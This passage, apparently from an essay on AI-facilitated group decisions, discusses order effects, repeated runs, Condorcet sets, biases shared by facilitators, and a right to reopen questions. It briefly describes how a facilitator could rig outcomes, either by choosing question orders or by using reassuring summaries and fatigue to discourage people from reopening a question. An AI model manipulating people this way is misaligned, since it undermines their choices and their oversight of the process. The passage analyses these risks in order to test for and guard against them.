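If a tenth of all possible orders lead to a different conclusion, ten runs in random orders will include none of them about a third of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The orders must also be a fair sample, since a facilitator could otherwise pick ones that lead to the same conclusion.

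Requiring every run to agree favors present practice, as requiring a unanimous vote does, because present practice continues wherever the runs differ. An AI could instead report everything that the runs supported. *The Condorcet set*, which deals with linked claims, suggests looking for views that are at least adequate by majority standards when there is no single majority view. Each of the three judges' positions on the claims P, Q and R agrees with the majority on two claims, and no consistent position agrees on all three. An AI that listed all three positions would report its findings accurately, and people would still have to choose among them.

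### Other facilitators and the right to reopen

Repeated runs by one facilitator share its habits. If it always describes posterity in the same slightly unattractive way, the runs will agree whatever the order of the questions, and all be wrong in the same direction. Comparing it with independent facilitators could reveal this, but two models that different companies trained on similar conversations might have the same habit. Before treating agreement between facilitators as evidence, the experimenter would have to test the comparison on a known bias, for example by building one into a facilitator and seeing whether comparing it with the others reveals it.

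Two rival facilitators could also take turns making proposals within one process. This prevents extreme results, because either can propose returning to present practice. But whoever proposes last still has an advantage, because they can choose any option that beats the current one. A fair test would give each facilitator the last turn equally often and compare the results.

The people who answer could have the same right. Any of them could add an option or request a comparison that the facilitator skipped. One request would undo the four votes on the plane, but it would not settle the cycle of freedom, equality and posterity, because two of the three people would always have a reason to reopen the result. The group would need to limit requests, and the last person to make one would decide the outcome.

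This right also conflicts with the formal standard. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence the changes they make. A facilitator could make people less likely to reopen a question by giving a reassuring summary or by continuing until everyone is tired. Meeting the standard strictly would mean settling the rules in advance and letting nobody change them, which is dangerous while nobody knows how to write those rules correctly.

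A right to reopen questions may therefore be worth having even though it leaves the facilitator some influence. The laboratory test with paid groups of three could also measure whether people would use this right, by counting the groups that ask to go back after the four votes. Half the groups could see a record of every earlier option, and half could see only the latest proposal. If the groups without the record rarely asked, the right would protect people only when they can see the option they started with.
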